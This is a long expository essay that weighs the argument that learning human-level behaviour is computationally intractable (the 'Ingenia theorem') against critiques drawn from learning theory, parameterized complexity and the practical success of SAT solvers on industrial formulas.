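Abbe and Sandon adopted the definition because they had encountered another form of the trivial learner. They were studying neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights a little after each example or small batch. They considered it "not meaningful" to ask whether such training can learn a known function if the designer also chooses the starting weights, because the designer can set the network to compute that function. They also proved that a suitable starting network, chosen without knowing the target function, lets this training imitate any efficient learning algorithm. A proof that deep learning fails where other efficient methods succeed therefore has to restrict the training further.

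One such restriction is that the learner starts from random weights. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) proves a hardness result of this kind for a single, simple function. Its inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and its output is the remainder when their sum is divided by 8. Under a cryptographic assumption, a fully connected network whose starting weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative can't learn this function to high accuracy in polynomial time.

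The proof uses a symmetry. Flipping the sign of an input has the same effect as flipping the signs of the weights attached to it, and the random start makes both signs equally likely. The network must therefore do equally well on every version of the target in which some inputs have flipped signs. There are 2^d ways to flip d inputs, so a learner that can't be set up in advance for one target must in effect learn a whole class of them.

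Symmetry arguments don't always produce a large class. Reordering a string's bits doesn't change whether it has an odd number of 1s, so this symmetry gives only one target. *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022) instead measures how strongly the network's output correlates with the target before training, and generally finds lower accuracy where the correlation is lower. Results like these can apply to one fixed target because they also fix the learner. A similar result about human data would rule out only particular networks with particular starting weights, and an engineer could try others.

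### Fixing only the inputs

A theorist can also fix the distribution of inputs and let the target rule vary over a class. In *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions*, Benedek and Itai (1991) proved that a class is learnable under a given input distribution exactly when it has a finite *ε-cover* for every ε above zero. An ε-cover is a list of rules such that every rule in the class is within distance ε of some rule on the list. The distance between two rules is the probability of drawing an input that they label differently.

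A learner that knows the distribution can prepare a finite list of rules in advance and choose the one that disagrees with the fewest examples. The list must be an ε-cover, meaning that every rule in the class differs from some rule on the list with probability at most ε. N(ε) denotes the size of the smallest ε-cover. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, gives bounds from earlier work on the number of examples needed to reach error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. More than (32/ε) × ln(N(ε/2)/δ) examples are enough, and fewer than log₂((1 − δ) × N(2ε)) are too few.

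Fixing the distribution can make an unlearnable class easy to learn, as an example from Kulkarni shows. The inputs are points between 0 and 1, and each rule in the class gives label 1 either to all points or only to some finite set of them. These rules can label any number of points in every possible way, so the VC dimension is infinite and no learner succeeds on all distributions. But if the points are uniformly distributed, the probability of hitting a given finite set is zero, so all the finite sets count as the same rule and a cover needs only two entries. A single example is almost surely enough to tell which of the two is right.

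Kulkarni uses the example to warn against learners that return an arbitrary rule that fits the data. If the target labels every point 1, a rule that assigns 1 only to the points seen so far fits the data but is wrong almost everywhere else.

Fixing the distribution does not always make a class learnable. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the class contains every measurable set of them. Then for each n, the class includes the rule "the nth binary digit is 1". Any two of these rules disagree on half of the points, so the class has no finite cover and is unlearnable. But if we also fix the target, the class has one member and N(ε) is 1 for every ε. The lower bound is then negative, and the hard-coded learner needs no examples.

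Benedek and Itai's learner knows the input distribution, and defenders of the Ingenia theorem reply that engineers don't. For rules of the form "the label is the i-th bit", *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) reports that, on some distributions, a learner that doesn't know the distribution needs more labelled examples than one that does, and that the gap grows without limit as the input strings get longer.

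Learnability is harder to characterize for a family that contains more than one distribution but not all of them, such as the distributions that people might plausibly produce. Benedek and Itai conjectured that a class is learnable over a family if, for each ε, a single limit on the size of the cover holds for every distribution in the family. Kulkarni proved some special cases, but the conjecture later turned out to be false.

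### Fixing the distribution before the sample grows

Suppose we keep the list of 2,000 strings that was bad for m = 1,000 and collect more data. A learner that memorises every label it sees will not yet have seen about 1,200 of the strings after 1,000 examples, but after 10,000 only about 13 will be left. To make the learner keep failing, we need a longer list.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, argue that this is a poor description of practice, where the source of data stays the same while the engineer collects more. A *learning curve* plots a learner's error against the number of examples. The PAC model bounds the highest point that any distribution's curve reaches at each sample size, and no single distribution need have a curve like that. They study this requirement instead:

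> There is one learner whose expected error after n examples is at most C × R(cn), for every n and every distribution that the class can label correctly. The positive constants C and c can depend on the distribution but not on n.

R is the rate at which the error falls. Unlike in the PAC model, C and c may depend on the distribution. Bousquet and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases, there are only three possibilities for the best rate:

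| Best rate | Example of a class |
|---|---|
| Exponential, e^(−n) | "Label 1 from t upwards", for whole numbers |
| Linear, 1/n | "Label 1 from t upwards", for all real numbers |
| Arbitrarily slow | All measurable rules on the real numbers |

A guessing game explains the difference between the first two rows. A questioner names inputs one at a time, and an opponent labels each one so that some rule in the class fits all the labels so far. With real numbers, the questioner can keep halving the interval that contains the threshold t, and both labels remain possible forever. With positive whole numbers, a single label of 1 leaves only finitely many thresholds. The best rate is exponential exactly when no questioning strategy keeps both labels possible forever. A similar game, in which the questioner names more and more inputs per round, distinguishes classes with a linear rate from those with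 arbitrarily slow rates.

Some classes that are not PAC learnable even have exponential rates. In one example from Bousquet and colleagues, the inputs come in separate blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each rule labels some of the items in one block 1 and everything else 0. For any sample size, some distribution on a large enough block makes the learner fail. But if the distribution is fixed, the first example with label 1 reveals the block, leaving only finitely many rules. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with $Q$-Aggregation* (2026) studies whether the two kinds of guarantee are compatible when both are achievable.

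This theory concerns the number of examples and leaves out running time, so it doesn't contradict the Ingenia theorem. But it means we can infer little about the learning curve on human data from the worst case over all distributions, even when we consider only the number of examples.

### A learner that nobody can write down

The hard-coded learner doesn't help an engineer, who would have to know the program before writing the learner. Cryptographers have the same problem with hash functions, which turn strings of any length into short ones. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) starts from the fact that there are more strings of up to n bits than n-bit outputs, so two of the strings must share an output. A short, fast program that prints such a pair therefore exists for every hash function. A hash function counts as secure if nobody can find such a pair, but whether anybody can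 find one is not a mathematical property of the function.

The traditional remedy is to treat the function as a random member of a family. Rogaway finds this unnatural for SHA-1, a hash function published by the US standards agency NIST, because NIST never indicated that it had chosen the function at random. Treating human behaviour as a random draw from a family of possible behaviours raises a similar difficulty, because someone would have to specify the family and justify the choice.

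One could instead insist on a learner that somebody can actually write down, but that alone doesn't make hardness provable. Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, describes one that fits in a few lines. Given n examples, it lists the first log n possible computer programs, runs each as a learning algorithm on 99% of the data within a time limit, and keeps whichever result does best on the remaining 1%. Suppose some other learner, working within the same time limit, has error G(n) on a given distribution. For large enough n, the error of Nakkiran's learner is at most

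G(0.99n) + 15 × √(log log n / n).

This holds for every distribution, and the search takes only slightly longer than the time limit. If any efficient learner, hard-coded or not, does well on human data, this one eventually does about as well.

A similar search works when the string length grows instead of the sample size. For strings of n bits, a learner can test the first log n programs on a moderate number of examples, allowing each program n³ steps per string. If one program computes the targets for all n within that time, the search finds an accurate program for every large enough n. So no proof can show that such a sequence of targets is asymptotically hard to learn, even if the proof only has to cover learners that anyone could write today.

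As Nakkiran stresses, "large enough" here means impractically large. With n examples, the learner reaches only programs of up to about log log n bits. To reach all 10-bit programs, it needs about 2^1024 examples, or roughly 10^308, and 10 bits are too few for a useful learning algorithm.

Ordinary exhaustive search needs far less data but far too much time. By a formula in *Understanding Machine Learning*, about 100,000 examples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, a 1,000-bit program whose error is within ten percentage points of the best such program's. But the search has to go through up to 2^1000 programs, even when a good one is known to be among them.

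A useful hardness result for human data would therefore have to show that a learner is hard to find. Rogaway's remedy is to state security theorems so that they explicitly convert any known method for breaking a protocol into a method for finding a collision. A similar theorem about learning would convert any known learner for human data into a known solution to a problem that people have failed to solve. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof contains an explicit conversion, but it doesn't work with a learner that succeeds only on human data.

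## How do defenders justify requiring success on every distribution?

The conversion would work if a learner of human behaviour also had to succeed on every other distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues include that requirement in their formal problem but say little to defend it, and they do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy's critique. A full statement of their case therefore has to draw on a public comment, arguments they made for other purposes, and repairs that Guerzhoy considers on their behalf.

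### Data that an efficient program could produce

The Ingenia theorem uses distributions that efficient programs can sample, since Hirahara's examples come from circuits of moderate size. A hardness proof that depended on distributions no efficient program can sample would be easy to dismiss, because people might be physically unable to produce the data. Guerzhoy says that both the paper and a 2023 post by van Rooij on X imply that this restriction to samplable distributions is significant.

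The restriction to samplable distributions is significant, but it answers a different objection. Human behaviour is probably samplable, but so is the output of practically any program, including one that prints English sentences with their letters shuffled. The theorem applies to human data only if the distribution that defeats a given learner is a human one, and samplability does not ensure that.

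Blanc and colleagues prove that some concept classes that are unlearnable in the standard model become learnable when the learner has to handle only samplable distributions. This gives critics some support, because narrowing the distributions further, to those produced by human behaviour, might make more classes learnable.

### An engineer who does not know the distribution

Dr. Ingenia can draw samples from D but never sees a description of it, and real engineers are in the same position with human behaviour. A defender could argue that someone who can't tell which distribution the data comes from needs a method that works on every distribution.

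That follows only if the engineer knows nothing at all about the distribution. The designer of the brightness learner did not know which photographs would arrive, how many would be dark or where the threshold lay. Infinitely many distributions were possible, but 369 images are enough for any of them because the designer knew that the label depended on average brightness. Engineers also know a good deal about human behaviour, such as the rules of chess. For situations that include pictures, Guerzhoy also mentions the hierarchical structure of natural images. Such knowledge lets engineers rule out many distributions before seeing any data, although nobody has shown that it rules out enough to make learning tractable.

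An engineer can also test the program afterwards instead of relying on a guarantee in advance. Suppose a learner with no guarantee outputs a program, and the engineer tries it on 10,000 fresh samples. Whatever the distribution, the success rate in the test will be within two percentage points of the true rate with a probability above 99.9%. The procedure in the proof of the Ingenia theorem relies on a test like this. The test is harder to run for human behaviour, because somebody has to judge whether each reply is one that a person might have given, but the engineer still doesn't need to know D.

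### What a claim of inevitability requires

Van Rooij and colleagues are replying to AI companies that call human-level AI inevitable. They describe building a human-like AI as a search through a space of possible systems. A search that is bound to succeed needs a tractable procedure, so the companies would have to prove both that such a procedure can exist and that they have it. Testing a system after it is built would not be enough. The Ingenia theorem is supposed to show that the companies cannot give this proof.

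The demand for proof is reasonable if "inevitable" is meant literally. It is easy to show that a procedure for producing a suitable program can exist, because if the program exists, so does a learner hard-coded to print it. Showing that one has such a procedure is much harder, and no company has done it. This argument does not depend on the Ingenia theorem or any other result about the complexity of learning.

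The theorem is meant to support a stronger conclusion, that claims of inevitability are "false and misleading". To do that, it would have to rule out every procedure the companies might have, but it rules out only those that work on all distributions. A company needs only a procedure that works on human data. Even with this objection, the claims of inevitability can be called unproven, but the theorem doesn't show that they are false.

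Most predictions about technology also don't claim that the outcome is inevitable. Nobody in 2012 had a proof that a neural network would learn to classify the ImageNet photographs. A forecast extrapolated from past results may be wrong, but the lack of a proof doesn't refute it.

Van Rooij and colleagues go further and say that any system built in the next few decades or so is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. A missing guarantee can't support this, because without a guarantee the chance of success could still be 90%, or it could be tiny. The theorem's probability of success, δ(n), is the learner's chance of doing well on a distribution picked to defeat it. To say how likely engineers are to succeed with human data, one would also need to know how likely human behaviour is to be one of the hard distributions, which the paper doesn't estimate.

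### People with pen and paper

The most direct way to fill the gap would be to show that human behaviour is itself nearly arbitrary. Van Rooij and colleagues mention two properties of cognition that point in this direction. One is *productivity*, the ability in principle to produce infinitely many different thoughts and sentences. The other is *Turing-completeness*, the ability in principle to compute anything computable, given pen and paper. They use both to argue that the engineer's programming language should be expressive, not to describe the data. Guerzhoy considers applying Turing-completeness to the data as well. If people can execute any algorithm, records of what they do could include the inputs and outputs of any algorithm, including those that are hard to learn.

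For example, a clerk could have a card with the key 1011 and receive strings of four bits. For each string, the clerk counts the places where the key and the string both have a 1, and answers whether the count is odd or even. For 1100 the answer is "odd". A learner could work out this key by solving equations, as with Hirahara's examples. But a clerk with longer instructions could compute a pseudorandom function by hand. If one-way functions exist, then for every efficient learner there is a task that a person could do with pen and paper but that the learner could not learn from the clerk's answers.

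Unlike the Ingenia theorem, that is a statement about human behaviour. Its weakness is that the card may count as part of the situation, in which case the learner sees it along with the string. The answer then follows from the card and the string by a short procedure that is the same for every clerk, and an engineer who knows the procedure can write it down. Guerzhoy adds that if the training data contains Python code for every algorithm that people execute, the learning problem is very likely tractable. He concedes that no existing Python code generates human-like behaviour in general.

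If the card is hidden, the learner fails. But a human colleague who watched the clerk all day would fail too, so failing here would not make an AI system less human-like. Guerzhoy's extreme case is the one-time pad, a cipher whose secret key is as long as the message. Nobody can predict the ciphertext without the pad, and he considers learning to do so neither a natural nor an interesting problem. A defender who relies on hard subsets of human behaviour would have to show that those subsets matter in themselves.

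Human working memory is small, so people also write down intermediate steps when they carry out long calculations. If the data includes those steps, learning may be much easier. For example, it is difficult to predict the middle digits of a long multiplication from the two factors, but each line of the working follows from the previous ones by simple rules. Guerzhoy also doubts that people execute arbitrary algorithms. They may use only algorithms that somebody already knows, or close variants of them.

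Turing-completeness also concerns what a person could do with unlimited time, paper and patience, whereas D gives the probabilities of actual situations and behaviours. People presumably rarely compute pseudorandom functions by hand. In AI-by-Learning, a learner only has to do slightly better than chance on average across situations, so rare hard cases would not make the whole distribution hard.

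Defenders can also argue from productivity, without using ciphers. In van Rooij and colleagues' example, a person can play chess, work out why an opponent has angrily left the room, and use the scene in a novel years later. No list of separate skills would be long enough to cover all such cases, and a system that had only memorised past behaviour would fail in them.

But a large range of behaviour can still have simple rules behind it. The learner for AND rules needs about 16,600 examples, even though there are 10^30 possible strings. A standard explanation of productivity in cognitive science is that the mind combines a limited stock of parts according to rules, as a grammar combines words. If that is right, human behaviour is both endless and highly structured. It might still be hard to learn, since pseudorandom functions also have short descriptions. Guerzhoy says it would be very interesting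 to prove that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary in an interesting sense, but that the paper does not prove this.

### Why theorists ask for worst-case guarantees

A defender might also say that van Rooij and colleagues only followed the normal practice of computer science. Theorists usually study the worst case, and Valiant's model allows every distribution. In his 1984 paper, the distribution represents how often examples occur in nature. These frequencies are unknown in advance and may be far more complicated than the rule to be learned. With a guarantee for every distribution, the designer doesn't have to model them. The learner for AND rules shows that such a guarantee is sometimes achievable.

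Worst-case guarantees are also easy to combine. A simple version of quicksort, a common sorting method, always splits the list at its first item. It needs about 28 million comparisons to sort a million items in random order, but about 500 billion if they are already sorted. A programmer who uses this version inside a larger program has to consider what lists the rest of the program will produce, which is unnecessary with a method that is fast on every list.

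Boosting, which Robert Schapire introduced in 1990, is the best illustration in learning theory of why a learner may need to succeed on every distribution. It turns a learner that is only slightly better than chance into an accurate one. Boosting runs the weak learner on the examples, gives more weight to those that the resulting program got wrong, and runs the learner again. After many rounds, the programs vote on each new case. Each change of weights creates an artificial distribution, so the weak learner has to do better than chance on distributions that nobody foresaw.

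*Understanding Machine Learning* gives a bound for AdaBoost, a later version of the method. If the weak learner is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ in every round, then after T rounds the vote is wrong on at most this fraction of the training examples:

e^(−2γ²T)

With 1,000 examples and a weak learner that is right 60% of the time, γ is 0.1, and 346 rounds bring the bound on the training error below 1 in 1,000, so the vote gets every training example right. This guarantee would not hold for a weak learner that worked only on the original distribution.

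These are good reasons to want a learner that succeeds on every distribution. But the lack of such a learner doesn't show that learning is hard on any particular distribution. For example, the simple version of quicksort works well on shuffled lists, even though it is slow in the worst case.

Defenders can use a point made by Guerzhoy himself, who says that a proof about human behaviour would need a rigorous mathematical definition of its distribution, which nobody has. If so, they may argue, worst-case analysis is the only rigorous analysis available. That may be true, but then there is currently no rigorous result about human data. Guerzhoy suggests that one could perhaps check a reduction to human data empirically, though not prove it.

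*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, overstates this point by claiming that computational complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because its results mainly concern deterministic methods that solve every instance of a problem. Hirahara's theorem also covers randomized methods, and modern encryption depends on problems being hard on typical instances. Complexity theory can have practical consequences when it deals with the instances that people encounter. The Ingenia theorem does not deal with such instances of human behaviour, so the post's complaint about full generality is justified in this case.

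### Perfect data and a low bar

Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem because they allow their hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, perfect samples, any method and a very low bar for success. They argue that if even Dr. Ingenia must fail, real engineers have no hope. But none of these advantages makes up for replacing human data with arbitrary data.

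Boosting also makes the low bar look less generous. If a learner does slightly better than chance on every distribution, boosting can produce accurate predictions by having many of its programs vote. For such a learner, beating chance is therefore almost as demanding as being accurate. The two requirements are not exactly equivalent in AI-by-Learning, because the combined program may exceed the size limit K. Boosting gives no such guarantee on a single distribution, which is the case engineers face. A learner there may easily find some weak pattern in human behaviour and never get any further, so the low bar is a much larger concession in that case.

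Dr. Ingenia also lacks sources of information that real engineers have. The engineer may use "any method" on the samples, but in the proof the samples are the only source of information. Real engineers can also ask people questions of their choice, and ask them to explain their answers or show their working. Valiant's original model included an oracle that answered questions chosen by the learner, and he used it to prove that ORs of AND rules are learnable if the rules never require a 0. Such extra information doesn't help with every distribution. But because Dr. Ingenia lacks it, van Rooij and colleagues' idealisations don't all favour their engineer, even apart from the choice of D.

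### What van Rooij recommends for other intractable models

Van Rooij has spent much of her career on what to do when a model is intractable. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), she argued that human cognitive capacities must be computable with realistic resources, because brains and lifetimes are finite. The thesis implies that a psychologist's intractable model of a capacity can't be right as it stands, since people do have the capacity. *Cognition and Intractability* (2019), a textbook she wrote with Blokpoel, Kwisthout and Wareham, explains the mathematical methods for applying the thesis.

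The next step is usually to revise the model. In *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) explain that an NP-hard model may be largely correct but too general, covering both what people can do and much that they can't. The remedy is to look for structure in the inputs people actually encounter.

Their example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks whether a round trip through a set of cities can stay within a given length. The problem is NP-hard in general but almost trivial if the cities lie on a circle. It remains fairly easy if most of them lie on the outer boundary and only a few are inside. A method by Deineko and colleagues takes, up to a constant factor,

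2^k × k² × n

steps for n cities with k of them inside the boundary. For 100 cities with five inside, that is 80,000. With 50 inside, it is about 3 × 10^20. Theorists call a problem *fixed-parameter tractable* if all the explosive growth depends on a quantity such as k, so that the problem stays manageable as long as k is small.

Van de Pol and colleagues applied this approach to theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs. They modelled it as updating beliefs about beliefs in a formal logic, and proved that the model is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. They then looked for the source of the difficulty instead of concluding that people can't reason about beliefs. Their proofs showed that the source is not the depth of nesting, as in "you believe that I believe that you believe", which many researchers had suspected. They then examined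 which other features of the inputs were responsible.

For AI-by-Learning, following the same advice would mean asking which features of human data might make learning tractable and studying the problem with those features built in. Guerzhoy's demand that a proof take account of the structure of human behaviour is much the same. Van Rooij and colleagues repeat the advice in the paper that contains the Ingenia theorem. They write that when a theory of some capacity is intractable, researchers should look for a minimal revision that makes it tractable and preserves the ideas behind it, but they don't look for such a revision of AI-by-Learning.

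Defenders could justify treating human understanding and engineering differently. People plainly do understand one another's beliefs, so an intractable model of that ability must be wrong. Engineers, by contrast, may be attempting something that can't be done, so a model of their task doesn't have to be revised just because it is intractable.

This distinction is fair, and it means the tractable cognition thesis doesn't prove that machines can learn from human data. But the example of the cities applies whether the solver is a person, a computer or an engineer. The problem can be hard when every map is allowed without being hard on maps with few inner cities.

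The thesis is also awkward for van Rooij's side, because it counts against the idea that human behaviour is too irregular for any feasible learner. Van Rooij and colleagues include learning in their list of cognitive capacities. Children come to behave like the people around them within a few years, from a limited sample of those people's behaviour, and according to the thesis they do so with realistic resources. So at least one kind of learner can cope with human data. This doesn't tell anyone how to build such a learner, because a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, which may already contain much of what an engineer would have to discover.

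Restricting the inputs risks making a model narrower than the capacity it is meant to explain. In *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences*, Adolfi, van de Braak and Woensdregt (2024) say that a model violates "cognitive scope" if its assumptions conflict with how general the capacity is in real life. Adolfi is also one of the people behind the Ingenia theorem. A version of AI-by-Learning limited to remarks about the weather might well be tractable, but it would have little to do with human-level AI. A useful restriction would have to exclude the secret shares and keep the chess player who writes a novel. Nobody has yet proposed such a restriction and proved a theorem about it.

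### The defenders' position in 2026

Van Rooij and Guest returned to the subject in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* in June. They treat the theorem as settled and offer no new argument for allowing arbitrary distributions. They say that training AI systems to reach human-level cognition is intractable and that the sun will die out before anyone succeeds. The theorem doesn't give a timescale like that, even for the distributions it applies to, because it describes how running time grows with the size of the situations without fixing the time for any particular size.

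Defenders have become more careful about the scope of their claim. In the preprint, van Rooij and Guest wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable way", though they allowed in a footnote that such systems may predict or mimic human performance on well-circumscribed tasks. In the published version, they changed "cannot possibly" to "cannot realistically" and limited the claim to approximation that is reliable and "domain-general", meaning that it holds across all kinds of subject matter.

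After this concession, the dispute is about the effect of breadth. Suppose that human behaviour consisted of 1,000 narrow tasks, each of them learnable, and that a learner could always tell which task a situation belonged to. It could then learn each task separately, using roughly 1,000 times as much data and computation as for a single task, which is a large but fixed factor. Tasks too rare to supply enough examples would add little to the average error. So if breadth makes learning intractable, it must be because some situations combine tasks in new ways. Van Rooij and Guest do not prove that such combinations are hard to learn, and the Ingenia theorem does not cover them.

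## Why are SAT solvers fast on a problem that is NP-complete?

Guerzhoy's comparison is with Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP. Computer scientists have decades of practical experience with it. As Buss (2018) pointed out in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, programs called SAT solvers almost routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands or even millions of variables. Yet they fail on some formulas with a few hundred variables.

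A solver looks for an assignment of true and false that satisfies a list of *clauses*, all of which must hold. Each clause is an OR of variables, any of which may have a NOT in front. Here is an example with five variables:

1. NOT p OR NOT r OR s
2. NOT r OR t
3. NOT s OR NOT t
4. q OR r

Five variables have 32 possible assignments, so we could simply try them all. With 1,000 variables there are about 10^301.

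### Conflict-driven clause learning

Most modern solvers use a method from the mid-1990s called *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL. ("Learning" here means deducing a new clause, not generalising from examples.) The solver begins by guessing. Suppose it sets p, then q, then r to true. After the last guess, clause 1 can hold only if s is true, and clause 2 only if t is true, so the solver sets both to true. This step is called *propagation*. Now clause 3 is false, which is a conflict.

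The solver then works backwards to find the cause. By clause 3, s and t can't both be true. But t had to be true because r was, by clause 2, so s and r can't both be true. And s had to be true because p and r were, by clause 1. So p and r can't both be true, and the solver adds this as a new clause:

5. NOT p OR NOT r

The guess about q did not contribute to the conflict, so the solver goes back to the point where it had set only p. Clause 5 now forces r to be false, and clause 4 forces q to be true. Setting s to false satisfies the remaining clauses.

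Clause 5 rules out eight of the 32 assignments at once. An older method that only backtracks would run into the same conflict again if it later tried p and r with a different value of q. In a formula with a million variables, one learned clause can prevent an enormous number of these repeated conflicts.

Each backward step combines two clauses. From "v OR w" and "NOT v OR u", the solver infers "w OR u", a rule called *resolution*. If the formula has no solution, the solver eventually derives a contradiction, and the clauses it has learned amount to a resolution proof that no solution exists. For such a formula, as Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) explain in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, a CDCL solver can't finish in fewer steps than the shortest resolution proof contains, however it chooses its guesses.

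### Formulas from industry

Many large formulas come from checking hardware and software. To check whether two circuits always give the same output, an engineer writes a formula that describes both circuits, gives them the same inputs and requires their outputs to differ. A solution gives an input for which the outputs differ, so if there is no solution, the circuits are equivalent.

The size of such a formula is evidently a poor guide to its difficulty. In their lecture course *Practical SAT Solving*, Iser and Schreiber (2026) compare two examples from the 2023 SAT Competition. One has 260,000 variables and 850,000 clauses, and a solver found a disagreement between the circuits in 1.33 seconds. The other has 4,000 variables and 13,000 clauses, but its circuits are equivalent, and no solver running on a single processor core could prove that within 5,000 seconds, though some parallel solvers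 could.

Worst-case bounds are not much better as a guide to how fast SAT solvers run. One well-known algorithm for formulas with three variables per clause has a running time bound of 1.364^n, where n is the number of variables. Szeider calculates that, at one step per nanosecond, it could need twice the age of the universe for 200 variables.

The SAT Competition takes place every year or so, and its organisers look for formulas that are still hard. In 2025 they used 400, and single-core solvers had up to 5,000 seconds for each. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the single-core winner solved 327 formulas, 173 of which had a solution. The best parallel solver solved 337 with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

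SAtRes (2026), a research group in Karlsruhe, reported in *Our FLoC 2026* that the 2026 winner of the single-core track solved 276 formulas. This total can't be compared directly with those of earlier years, because the organisers choose a new set of formulas each year, and the rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* allow anything from 300 to 600. The group's own solver, Mallob, solved 300 formulas using 32 cores for up to 1,000 seconds each, and 301 using 800 cores for up to 200 seconds. The second setup allowed five times the processor time but solved only one more formula, so most of the remaining formulas were apparently well out of reach.

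### Pigeons, random clauses and ciphers

Some of the formulas that are too hard for clause learning are simple to describe. The *pigeonhole* formulas state that n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes with no two pigeons sharing a hole. There is one variable for each combination of a pigeon and a hole, so 20 holes require 420 variables and 4,221 clauses. People can easily see that there is no solution, because there are more pigeons than holes. But Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes, and plain clause learning cannot solve the 20-hole case in any practical amount of time.

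Haken's bound applies to solvers that reason by resolution alone. The pigeons are interchangeable, so a solver can assume a particular order among them without changing whether the formula has a solution. The clauses that impose this order need not follow from the formula by resolution, so the bound doesn't cover solvers that add them. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti et al., 2026) describes how Mallob runs a program that detects and breaks symmetries in this way, along with other simplifications such as Gaussian elimination. Mallob won the parallel track that year.

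Random formulas have no such pattern to exploit. Suppose we choose m clauses at random, each with three of the n variables. A clause of this kind is false under one assignment in eight, so the expected number of solutions is

2^n × (7/8)^m.

The expected number of satisfying assignments of a random 3-SAT formula falls below 1 above about 5.2 clauses per variable, so large random formulas beyond that ratio almost never have a solution. In experiments, formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable earlier, at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and the hardest formulas lie around that threshold. For unsatisfiable random formulas in a certain range of ratios, every resolution proof is exponentially long with high probability. Mull and colleagues start from this result.

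An engineer can write a formula whose solutions are the inputs that produce a given output of SHA-256, a widely used hash function. Buss lists inverting a one-way function among the problems that experts expect to be hard for any feasible search procedure, not just for resolution. Nobody has proved this, and Iser and Schreiber note that cryptanalysts use SAT solvers to search for weak keys and for collisions in hash functions. Yet a formula for SHA-256 is not random, since it describes an orderly circuit that people designed, much like the circuits in hardware verification.

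### Why industrial formulas might be easier

SAT solvers do well on the formulas that engineers happen to write, but solvers that use clause learning are very slow on average on random formulas near the threshold. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay that argues against using complexity theory to predict limits on AI, gives the success of SAT solvers as an example of good average-case performance. But average-case performance depends on the distribution of formulas, so it isn't enough to say that SAT is hard only in the worst case and easy on average. An explanation has to identify what the formulas that engineers write have in common.

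One possible explanation is that the formulas have a small *backdoor*. *Backdoors to Satisfaction* (Gaspers and Szeider, 2011) defines a backdoor as a set of variables such that fixing their values turns the formula into one from an easy class. In the example above, p alone is a backdoor. If p is true, clause 1 shrinks to "NOT r OR s", and if p is false, clause 1 already holds. Either way, every remaining clause has at most two variables, and such formulas (2-SAT) are easy to solve. With a known backdoor of k variables, a solver has to solve at most 2^k easy formulas. For k = 20 that is about a million, even if the original formula has ten million variables.

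The evidence for backdoors is limited. Mull and colleagues say that some structured formulas seem to have small backdoors, but that the size of the smallest backdoor is so hard to find that researchers have measured it for only a small selection of formulas. Li, Chung and colleagues add in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021) that industrial formulas can have large backdoors as well as small ones.

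Other explanations start from a graph with one point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. *Treewidth* measures how far this graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a graph in which all n points are connected to one another has treewidth n − 1. If the treewidth is small, an algorithm can work through the formula piece by piece, in time that grows exponentially only with the treewidth, not with the number of variables. But this guarantee does not seem to be why solvers are fast. Li and colleagues report that many industrial formulas are easy despite having a large treewidth, and that treewidth alone doesn't correlate well with solving time. The algorithm behind the guarantee also works quite differently from clause learning.

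### Community structure

*Community structure* looked more promising. A graph has it if its points fall into groups with many lines inside each group and few between groups. The usual measure is *modularity*, which compares the share of lines inside the groups with the share expected if the lines were placed without regard to the groups. A graph made of c separate, identical groups has a modularity of 1 − 1/c. Researchers found that industrial formulas have much higher modularity than random ones, and that solvers tend to be faster when modularity is high. The explanation also seems plausible because engineers build systems out of modules.

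Mull and colleagues showed that high modularity doesn't make formulas easy to solve. They take any formula and add a new variable x, then add the clause "x OR y OR z" for every two old variables y and z. Setting x to true satisfies all the new clauses, so they don't affect whether the formula has a solution, but they make every variable share a clause with every other. They then make 20 copies of the result, each with its own variable names. No clause connects two copies, so each copy is a separate community and the combined formula has a modularity of 0.95. It has a solution exactly when the original formula does, so a fast method for highly modular formulas could be used to solve any formula quickly.

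Formulas like that don't arise in industry, so Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas that other researchers had designed to resemble industrial ones. In this model, one parameter sets the number of communities and another sets the fraction of clauses that stay within a single community. They proved that, with high probability, clause-learning solvers need exponential time on unsatisfiable formulas from the model, even when modularity is high, as long as the number of communities is below roughly n^(1/10).

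That condition is restrictive. Ignoring a constant factor, n^(1/10) is about 4 for a million variables, and with four communities the modularity can't exceed 0.75. But the paper's experiments suggest that the formulas stay hard with many more communities. So industrial formulas that solvers handle easily probably have another property that the model leaves out.

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in the way communities are nested inside larger communities, over several levels. They computed 49 measures of this hierarchy and tested them on 10,869 formulas from five categories, including verification, cryptography and random formulas. A classifier that used these measures assigned formulas to the right category about 99% of the time. This shows that the categories differ in their hierarchy, but not that the difference makes some of them easy. A statistical model based on the measures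 accounted for 83% of the variation in solving time. They also generated formulas with different hierarchies, and those with larger innermost communities, or with more subcommunities per community, tended to take longer to solve.

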